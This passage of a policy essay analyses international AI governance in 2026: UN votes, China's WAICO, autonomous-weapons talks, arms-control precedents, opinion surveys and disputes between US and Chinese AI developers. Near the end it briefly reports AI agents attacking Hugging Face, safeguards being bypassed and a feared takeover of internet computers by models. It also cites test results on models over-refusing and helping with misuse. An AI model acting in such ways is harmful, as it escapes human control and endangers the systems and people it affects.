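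A government that refuses a text written for 85 countries may still agree with its content. RSIS notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear forces. Yet the United States and China had already made their own promise in Lima about nuclear weapons, and after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent reported a broader one on military decisions. The two governments may prefer to settle such questions with each other, in terms vague enough to suit both.

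A week after A Coruña, the United States was almost alone in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote, but when it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of regulating technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

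The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the Russian nominee. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. At the meeting, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a "core issue".

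The dialogue opened in Geneva that July after organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). So the agenda leaned towards what China had asked for, but most UN members are developing countries that would want help with capacity-building whatever Washington or Beijing said.

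The United States has lost little at the UN so far. The panel can only publish reports, and two of its members are American scientists. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026) also reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sit on a new UN commission for spreading the benefits of AI. American companies are therefore taking part in UN work on AI even though their government objects to much of it. But they have no reason to press for the security measures Washington cares about most.

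### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. WAICO is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although China presents it as a supplement to the UN.

The launch improved China's standing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came to Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said there that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI, a remark that Xinhua, as China's state news agency, had an interest in reporting. Five months earlier, Washington had told the General Assembly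 that Guterres's own AI panel was beyond the UN's competence.

WAICO mainly offers practical help. China has promised about 5,000 training places through centres it will run with regional groups such as the African Union, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). It has also promised an AI system for weather warnings. Chinese companies' open models make the offer more attractive. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models almost a billion times, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

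The first members included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Membership soon reached 38. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India also stayed out.

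Beijing has also asked its rivals to join Waico. It invited the European Commission in October, Zerkalo.az reported. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that China would welcome the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Beijing risks almost nothing with such invitations, because Washington would either join a Shanghai-based body whose members China recruited or decline and make China look like the willing party.

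By early December 2026 WAICO had done little beyond organising itself, and nothing reported here amounted to a rule that developers had to follow. Xinhua reported that China was the first member to ratify the agreement, in early November. According to Yicai, a Chinese planning official said that month that the government was still working to get the organisation running and wanted to coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, at which Iran proposed a department for ethics.

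Critics think the rules will be written anyway and will favour Beijing. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO can matter without replacing existing bodies. By training officials and coordinating research, it can make China's approach seem normal, and its members can then promote that approach in more influential places. As he describes it, this approach gives each state control over information within its borders, free of international human rights law. Chatham House notes that when Chinese leaders call for human control of AI, they effectively mean control by party bodies such as the internet regulator.

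Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, is more sceptical in the same collection. She thinks WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries. It could still give Beijing a reliable group of supporters at the UN and open markets for Chinese AI, she thinks, and norms might spread along with the models rather than through official documents. The spread of models seems the more likely route to influence. A ministry that has trained its staff on Qwen and built its services around it will probably find Chinese testing standards convenient, whatever WAICO publishes.

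That route has its own weaknesses. Chatham House reports that Chinese agencies have discussed restricting foreign downloads of their companies' models, which would remove much of the attraction. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, doubts that companies can make much money from models they give away.

American refusals didn't create WAICO. Xi's initiative dates from 2023, when the United States was signing AI declarations at Bletchley Park and The Hague. American attendance at the UN or in Paris would hardly have persuaded Togo to turn down free training. Washington has lacked a competing offer. Its own group, Pax Silica, protects AI supply chains, and the partners that signed its November declaration include Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, VOA reported. These countries can contribute chips, capital, engineers or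 energy, and the group has much less to offer a country that is short of all four.

Third countries can also take part in more than one of these efforts. Pakistan and Senegal joined WAICO and endorsed the A Coruña document. Kenya endorsed it too and, if the list of founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* is right, also joined WAICO. Kenya is also a member of the network of testing institutes that leaves out China. As long as governments can join several bodies, China can gain standing without the United States losing any.

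### Staying in the room to weaken a text

A government that dislikes a proposed rule can often do more to stop it by attending than by leaving. Since 2014, countries have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want, but only if it attends. In *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025), Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to stop negotiations on a treaty.

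The General Assembly decides by majority, but opponents can weaken its texts too. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States did not, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the United States had strongly opposed any mandate to start treaty negotiations. The resolution provided only for informal consultations. By May 2025, more than 120 countries wanted a treaty.

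The convention's members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. After a week of argument, the conference agreed on 21 November to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord. The members have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia for most of that week's obstruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

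Washington and Moscow therefore got a good part of what they wanted. They avoided committing to a treaty and gained two years to develop weapons freely, a benefit that Min's theory of insincere negotiation would predict. But two years is much less than five, and the others can still push for binding rules. Washington and Moscow also received some criticism, though probably less than if they had walked out.

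The American position may be sincere, since a government can prefer a modest code that the main military powers follow to a strict treaty that they ignore. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". But blocking works only while the other countries accept the consensus rule, because they can write a treaty elsewhere if they lose patience.

### Landmines and biological weapons

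They have done so before, after talks under the same convention. In May 1996 its members agreed on weak restrictions on landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year and sign a complete ban on mines designed to kill or injure people. The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined late and asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. It couldn't block the text, so it withdrew. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States, Russia or China.

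The treaty still affected American policy. President Bill Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the military could find alternatives. George W. Bush dropped the goal, but in 2014 Barack Obama limited the use of these mines to the Korean Peninsula. Trump lifted that limit in 2020 and Biden restored it in 2022. American forces have hardly used such mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Some of this restraint might have happened without the treaty, because Congress banned exports in 1992, five years before it. The treaty also didn't stop Biden from agreeing in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

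The absence of a major power eventually hurt the treaty as well. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to withdraw from it because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up its mines.

The United States was much more successful at stopping a set of rules for biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and admit visitors. The Bush administration rejected it on 25 July 2001, when the draft was nearly complete. American officials said the protocol wouldn't catch cheats but would expose secrets about biological defence and the drug industry. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty.

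Other countries could have adopted the protocol among themselves, but they gave up within weeks. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. They didn't set up another group to work on verification until December 2022. Washington's refusal protected its laboratories, and no rival rules appeared. But the United States also gave up, for two decades, a possible way to look into other countries' laboratories, although the protocol might well have missed a carefully hidden programme.

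The two outcomes differed largely because of what the remaining countries could gain without the United States. Clearing minefields makes a country's own farmers safer even if the United States keeps its stockpile, but opening laboratories to inspectors mainly reassures other countries, and a country that does so wants the same reassurance in return. The protocol was therefore much less useful to the others without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. The rules of procedure also mattered, because the landmine negotiators could outvote the United States, while the biological weapons group worked by consensus.

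A verified limit on frontier models would resemble the biological weapons protocol. Other countries could hardly make it work without the United States or China, so either could stop it by refusing. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be more like the landmine ban, because the countries that joined could set a standard and press the major powers that stayed out to follow it. But it would probably affect those powers less than the landmine ban did, because armies see autonomous drones as a weapon of the future, whereas many officers already doubted the value of landmines in 1997.

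### Whom people trust to regulate AI

If refusing to join in damages a country's reputation, opinion surveys might show it. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports the median for each power, which is the middle result when the 25 countries are ranked.

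| Power | Median share who trust it to regulate AI effectively |
| --- | --- |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

Pew's survey doesn't show that the EU earned its lead by writing rules while the United States refused them. China signed the Paris statement and came last, so signing declarations evidently doesn't win much trust by itself. Pew also carried out the interviews between January and April 2025, so some people answered before the Paris summit, and everyone answered before the UN vote, the A Coruña summit and the launch of WAICO.

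Respondents were probably expressing a general opinion of each power. Someone who dislikes Trump is unlikely to trust the United States to regulate AI, and someone who fears the Chinese government is unlikely to trust China to do so, whatever agreements the two countries sign. Few people outside the field would have known who had signed the Paris statement. To show that refusal reduces trust, researchers would have to ask similar people the same question before and after a refusal, or tell a randomly chosen half of respondents about a refusal and compare the two groups' answers.

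## How the public judges leaders who talk or refuse

Political scientists have run randomised surveys on how the public judges leaders who reach out to a rival. They have paid much less attention to leaders who reject a rival's approach, so any loss of public support from refusing must mostly be inferred.

### Hawks and doves who reach out

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because voters trusted such a fierce anti-communist not to give too much away. Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the idea in April and May 2017 on a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Everyone read about an imaginary president in 2027 in a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as either a hawk, who favours confrontation, or a dove, who favours compromise. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in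 the Arctic, and the other half that he had left things as they were.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) concludes from a series of experiments that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation. In one, reaching out to China raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president but only 12 for a hawkish one. When respondents then learned that China had taken advantage, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost more. When they learned that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval but the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and the gesture also made him look moderate.

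Trump would therefore probably lose less public support by holding AI talks with China than a Democrat known for favouring compromise would. But the experiment probably overstates how much support any leader would lose by talking, because its imaginary president gave up a military position before China had done anything. A leader who agrees to an emergency line or an exchange on testing methods gives up very little.

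The experiment is even less informative about refusal. The president who changed nothing hadn't refused, since China hadn't asked him for anything. Few experiments seem to vary refusal itself. A useful one would tell all respondents that China had proposed AI talks, then randomly vary whether the president accepted, declined or set a condition. It would also vary the reason he gave, because a president who said "China would cheat" might lose quite different voters from one who said "the danger is exaggerated."

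### How an offer looks from the other country

A leader's reputation also affects how people abroad receive his offer. In two surveys in April and May 2021, the same two researchers asked about 4,600 Americans to imagine a Russian leader, either a hawk or a dove, who announced that he was closing either one or most of Russia's military bases in the Arctic. Respondents then chose whether the United States should reduce its own bases in return. One survey described the United States as the stronger power in the region, and the other described Russia as the stronger power.

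| Stronger in the Arctic | Russian offer | Americans who would reduce US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Close 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | Close 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Close 1 of 9 bases | 18% | Under 3 points, possibly chance |
| Russia | Close 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

In both surveys, respondents were 31 points more likely to think the leader wanted peace if he was a dove than if he was a hawk, even though both had closed the same single base. Closing most of the bases didn't reliably narrow the gap. So a hawkish reputation, which protects a leader at home, makes his offer less believable abroad.

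China's position in AI is most like that of the respondents whose country was weaker. If Chinese people reason as those Americans did, a small American gesture would win little support in China. The gesture that worked in the surveys reversed the local balance of power, and no American president is going to make that kind of offer on AI. However, the surveys covered only Americans, and closing a base is much easier to see and count than slowing down a laboratory.

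### The same proposal from Reagan and from Gorbachev

People also judge a proposal by who wrote it. In the 1980s researchers stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan to cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals drastically. The plan closely resembled one Gorbachev had made, but the researchers varied its supposed author. When they attributed it to Reagan, 90 percent of people thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 percent when they attributed it to an unnamed group of analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Gorbachev. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) is the standard account.

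Ross also describes a study of Stanford students who wanted their university to sell its investments in companies that did business in South Africa. The students compared two compromises, an immediate sale of some holdings and a deadline for selling all of them. When they heard that the university was about to choose the deadline, 85 percent rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession, but only 40 percent did when they heard that it was about to choose the immediate sale. The students seem to have seen a plan as a smaller concession simply because the university was offering it.

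Later researchers found the same pattern among people with far more at stake. Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes a summary of an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a real peace plan their own government had written and liked it less when they thought the Palestinians had written it. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were about as prone to such biases as individuals, which matters because small groups of officials make most foreign policy decisions.

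Some of this suspicion is reasonable. A rival is unlikely to propose a plan that hurts itself, so its sponsorship is evidence of a hidden drawback, such as a cap that would let China catch up. But anyone can find that drawback by reading the terms, and Americans who disliked the plan when it was attributed to Gorbachev had read the same terms as those who liked it when it was attributed to Reagan.

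An AI proposal from Xi would start at a disadvantage in the United States. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) surveyed 1,068 adult citizens in the week after the Beijing summit and found that 16 percent had a favourable opinion of him and 44 percent had an unfavourable one. If He Lifeng, rather than Bessent, had proposed the incident channel, many Americans would probably have asked what China wanted to learn from it.

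The old arms control result also suggests a way around the problem, since people rated a proposal credited to unnamed analysts almost as highly as one credited to Reagan. If scientists from both countries drafted a plan in unofficial talks, it would not carry a rival's name, and each government could present it at home as its own choice. This works less well if one side's officials boast about having written it.

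### What Americans tell pollsters

A voter can want talks with China without wanting limits on AI, but polls often don't separate the two. China Review News reported the poll with the highest support for cooperation, which YouGov ran for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) gives Chicago Council on Global Affairs results on relations with China in general. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll on slower development and stricter rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) report similar questions.

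| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTI and ReThink Media, 10–14 September | 1,000 registered voters | Manage AI risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, or advance AI as fast as possible? | 85% for working with China |
| Chicago Council, 10–21 July | US public | Friendly cooperation and engagement with China, or limiting the growth of its power? | 57% to 40% for cooperation |
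| Politico, September | US public | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind in order to reduce the danger? | Split |
| Change Research, April | Registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead? | Majority for stricter rules |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI development stop or slow down? | Slow down; very few would stop it |

The 85 percent figure probably overstates support for AI talks, because the winning option included the word "responsibly", which few people would oppose. In the same poll, 79 percent agreed that working with China on catastrophic threats served American national security, but that question combined AI with nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. Still, about three quarters of Republicans backed cooperation. Wording less favorable to talks would have to shift opinion a great deal to produce a majority for refusing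 them.

Support for limits depends more on the trade-offs involved. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided on slowing down if it might mean falling behind. When Change Research asked voters about a similar trade-off, a majority favored stricter rules, perhaps because a "rule" sounds less drastic than a slowdown. Wording can easily produce gaps this large. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

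Most respondents to the CBS News poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both wishes could come true if the two countries slowed down together. That is an argument for negotiating, although neither this poll nor the others in the table asked about a joint slowdown. A question about a verified limit on both countries would be much more relevant to the choice governments face.

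Competition with China also ranks lower among public priorities than speeches in Washington suggest. In an AP-NORC poll from October, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast.

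Trump's core supporters are more hawkish on China than other Republicans. Kafura reports that 63 percent of Republicans who identify with the MAGA movement would rather limit China's power than cooperate with it, while 57 percent of other Republicans prefer cooperation. But disliking China doesn't always mean wanting a hard line in talks. American Compass, a conservative think tank, classed 39 percent of Americans as China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Before the Beijing summit, 55 percent of these hawks preferred an economic deal, while 24 percent preferred a hard line.

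Opinion of China also moves quickly. Surveys by Napolitan News Service (2026) found that the share of voters calling China an enemy rose from 48 percent in June 2025 to 61 percent in March 2026, then fell to 47 percent on 11–12 May. The fall came before Trump's visit to Beijing, where he arrived on 13 May. A president who refuses talks because the public is hostile may therefore find that the hostility has faded a few months later.

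Chinese public opinion is harder to measure. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. This suggests Beijing faces less pressure at home to slow AI development. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and enthusiasm for AI products is weak evidence of what people think about talks with Washington. People in China may also hide disagreement with official policy. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found that more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did under a method that concealed individual answers. A poll showing that the Chinese public backs its government's position on AI talks would therefore probably overstate that support by a lot.

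### Congress and the administration

On 18 September 2026, just before Xi's visit to Washington that month, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press for talks with China. They asked for shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent crisis channel, measures to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. They also complained that the two countries had no reliable way to inform each other of AI risks, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

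Five days later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators wrote to Trump. The committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement. The senators were a little more cautious in the quoted parts, where they asked for discussions at the highest level, including on technology to verify whatever the two sides agree to. They still went further than the House members by raising verification.

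Views on talking with China don't split cleanly by party. In May the Republican senator James Lankford told Semafor that he supported the administration's dialogue and wanted it to lead to "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details, while Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, distrusted China. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat, argued after the November elections that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents in its systems "any more than we do".

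Limits are more contentious. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats in September on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. His objection is much weaker against a verified limit that also binds China.

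Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported a week before the summit that senior officials doubted anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. But China's spy chief had publicly warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and one US official thought the warning reflected private views in Xi's government. Officials who believed that had a reason to talk even if they didn't trust Beijing.

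### Rejecting limits in public while talking

Trump spent much of September rejecting limits on AI while Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed safety with China. On the 14th, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the 20th, Bessent proposed the notification system to He Lifeng. On the 22nd, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of the 24th, with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The same visit produced the incident channel.

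A notification system doesn't limit anyone's models, so it doesn't outright contradict the public line. That line protects Trump from the charge that he is letting China catch up, the argument his allies in Congress use against regulation, and reassures the supporters who want to contain China. It also lets him abandon the talks without an obvious defeat, since he never told anyone to expect a result.

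Ronald Reagan also attacked the antinuclear movement at home while partly serving its cause abroad. In 1981 he proposed that both superpowers give up their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, thinks the antinuclear mood influenced that proposal, though some officials disputed this. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "Soviet agents" had instigated the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. A leader can apparently denounce a movement and later sign an agreement it would have welcomed. Reagan did argue that the freeze was a bad way to prevent nuclear war, but he never called nuclear war a hoax.

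That difference could matter for Trump. Voters in Mattes and Weeks's experiment forgave a hawk because they assumed he wouldn't reach out without good reason. That assumption is harder to make about a president who has said there is no danger. If he later asks his supporters to accept real limits, those who believed him in September will wonder what the limits are for. He began to face this problem on 20 November, when he promised "joint guardrails" with Xi. A formal treaty would also need two thirds of the Senate, and senators who had repeated the "hoax" line would have to explain their votes.

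Voters who don't believe the public version may punish him for it anyway. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. That figure covers everything from jobs to data centres, so it doesn't show how much of the disapproval comes from his remarks on safety. Congress can also take up a cause that a president dismisses, as the House did over nuclear testing in 1986.

Trump's posts may also have made Chinese warnings less useful. He described the opposition to AI and data centres as a "conspiracy" that pleased only China. Anyone who accepts that will hear a Chinese official's concern about AI safety as part of the plot. This is reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount an idea because a rival proposed it, and Trump's posts encourage it. Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control, which Roytburg points out allowed Beijing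 to present itself as the responsible party.

Beijing agreed to the incident channel within days, so it doesn't seem to have taken the public version literally. Chinese officials had Bessent's actual proposal to judge by. The Los Angeles Times still thought it unclear whether Trump would negotiate in good faith, and a Chinese delegation with the same doubt might leave its best technical staff at home and avoid raising its real concerns.

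The most serious harm could come if Washington had to use the incident channel to explain that a break-in by American AI agents was an accident. The person answering in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether to believe a government whose president had called the danger of uncontrolled AI a hoax.

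## When AI developers refuse to deal with rival developers

Whoever speaks for the US government on the incident channel will usually be explaining how a company's model behaved, and companies have different reasons from governments for refusing to deal with rivals.

Competition law limits what two companies may agree to, whereas two governments can sign almost any agreement. Export rules can stop a company from helping a foreign rival. A company's training methods are trade secrets, and it can't make them secret again once an employee has explained them in a safety meeting. Its customers can switch to another product in an afternoon, and its investors expect growth. A company can also make commitments only for itself. An American developer that pauses for six weeks has little to fear from a Chinese developer that is seven months behind, but much to fear from an American competitor that keeps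 working.

### Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos

In the spring of 2026, at a meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic to give Beijing access to Mythos, the model that had helped to revive government talks. Anthropic's delegates refused. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian account of a New York Times report, notes that this was not an official Chinese request. Governments often use such unofficial talks to test an idea before raising it formally.

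The refusal followed from Anthropic's existing rules. The company had given Mythos only to the US government and about 40 partner organisations, to help them find and fix flaws in their own software. It also bars people in China from using any of its products, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an executive put the revenue lost to that extension in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

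The request alarmed the White House. Some officials took it as further proof that Beijing would use any channel to get the best American models, according to Highload. But the request also has a defensive explanation. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions from April, mentions that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Chinese companies run much of the same software as American ones, and none of the named launch partners was Chinese. Analysts at IDC China, a market research firm, called Mythos a serious threat to Chinese companies.

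Anthropic still had good reason to refuse to share the model, because it would find software flaws for attackers as well as defenders, and the company had no way to check which use Beijing intended. But Anthropic could share the repairs, since a fix to open-source software such as FFmpeg protects both Chinese and American users.

In June the US government took over part of the decision. After Amazon warned that it had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, the Commerce Department restricted access to the model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw it, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Until then, American export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order could stop even Anthropic's own staff in Britain or Canada from using the model. Two weeks later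 Washington allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic could have said yes to the think tank on its own in the spring, but under the June order it would have needed the government's permission.

### The Chinese companies that declined to meet

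In July 2026 several of China's leading technology companies declined to meet the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its members visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first such trip in seven years, and met officials, diplomats, think tank experts and some business representatives. Mike Kuiken, the vice-chairman, said the failure to get meetings with the technology companies was "itself a data point", according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026).

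Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies' own reasons are unclear, but they had grounds for caution even without an order from Beijing. The commission was gathering material for its annual report to Congress, which often recommends restrictions on Chinese technology, and its members arrived just as the US government accused Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company lawyer in any country would probably have advised against the meeting, so the refusals are weak evidence of hostility.

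The refusal may still have been a mistake. The commission will write its report anyway, and its members will now know less about what these companies fear and how they test their models.

### The dispute over distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, especially when the stronger model writes out its working step by step. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

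In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the US government went further in a charge against six Chinese firms, suggesting that the Chinese government knew. Beijing called the charge groundless. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because much of the evidence is in the records of the American companies that say they are the victims, and a question sent for distillation can look just like one from a paying customer.

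ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers' lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if they couldn't follow American ones so closely. Besides theft, they follow them through published research, methods that American companies have already proved to work, and gossip at parties in San Francisco.

Distillation gives American developers a commercial reason to keep Chinese rivals away from their models, but such barriers are hard to target precisely. Anthropic designed restrictions on Claude Fable 5 to keep out Chinese laboratories, but the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers, according to *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The company soon made some concessions.

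### Cooperation between rivals

Developers have cooperated across the same divide, though not very deeply. Open Philanthropy notes that 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risk below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep risk that low. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

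The frameworks were due by February 2025. At the end of that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published one. None was Chinese, and France's Mistral was also missing. Chinese developers had meanwhile published some safety work outside the Seoul process, so signing the Seoul commitments was evidently a poor guide to which companies would publish anything. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, made similar promises in China in December 2024. DeepSeek, which had never signed the Seoul commitments, published safety tests of its R1 model with an article in Nature in September 2025.

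In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude models in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack.

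That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken the terms of use, but kept access open for safety testing. The two companies could therefore cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute. This was easier because neither had to reveal how it had trained its models.

A similar exchange with a Chinese developer would be lopsided. American companies can already test Chinese open models without asking, but a Chinese laboratory can't test Claude without breaking Anthropic's rules.

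### Proposals to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown how a group of models could go wrong together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet.

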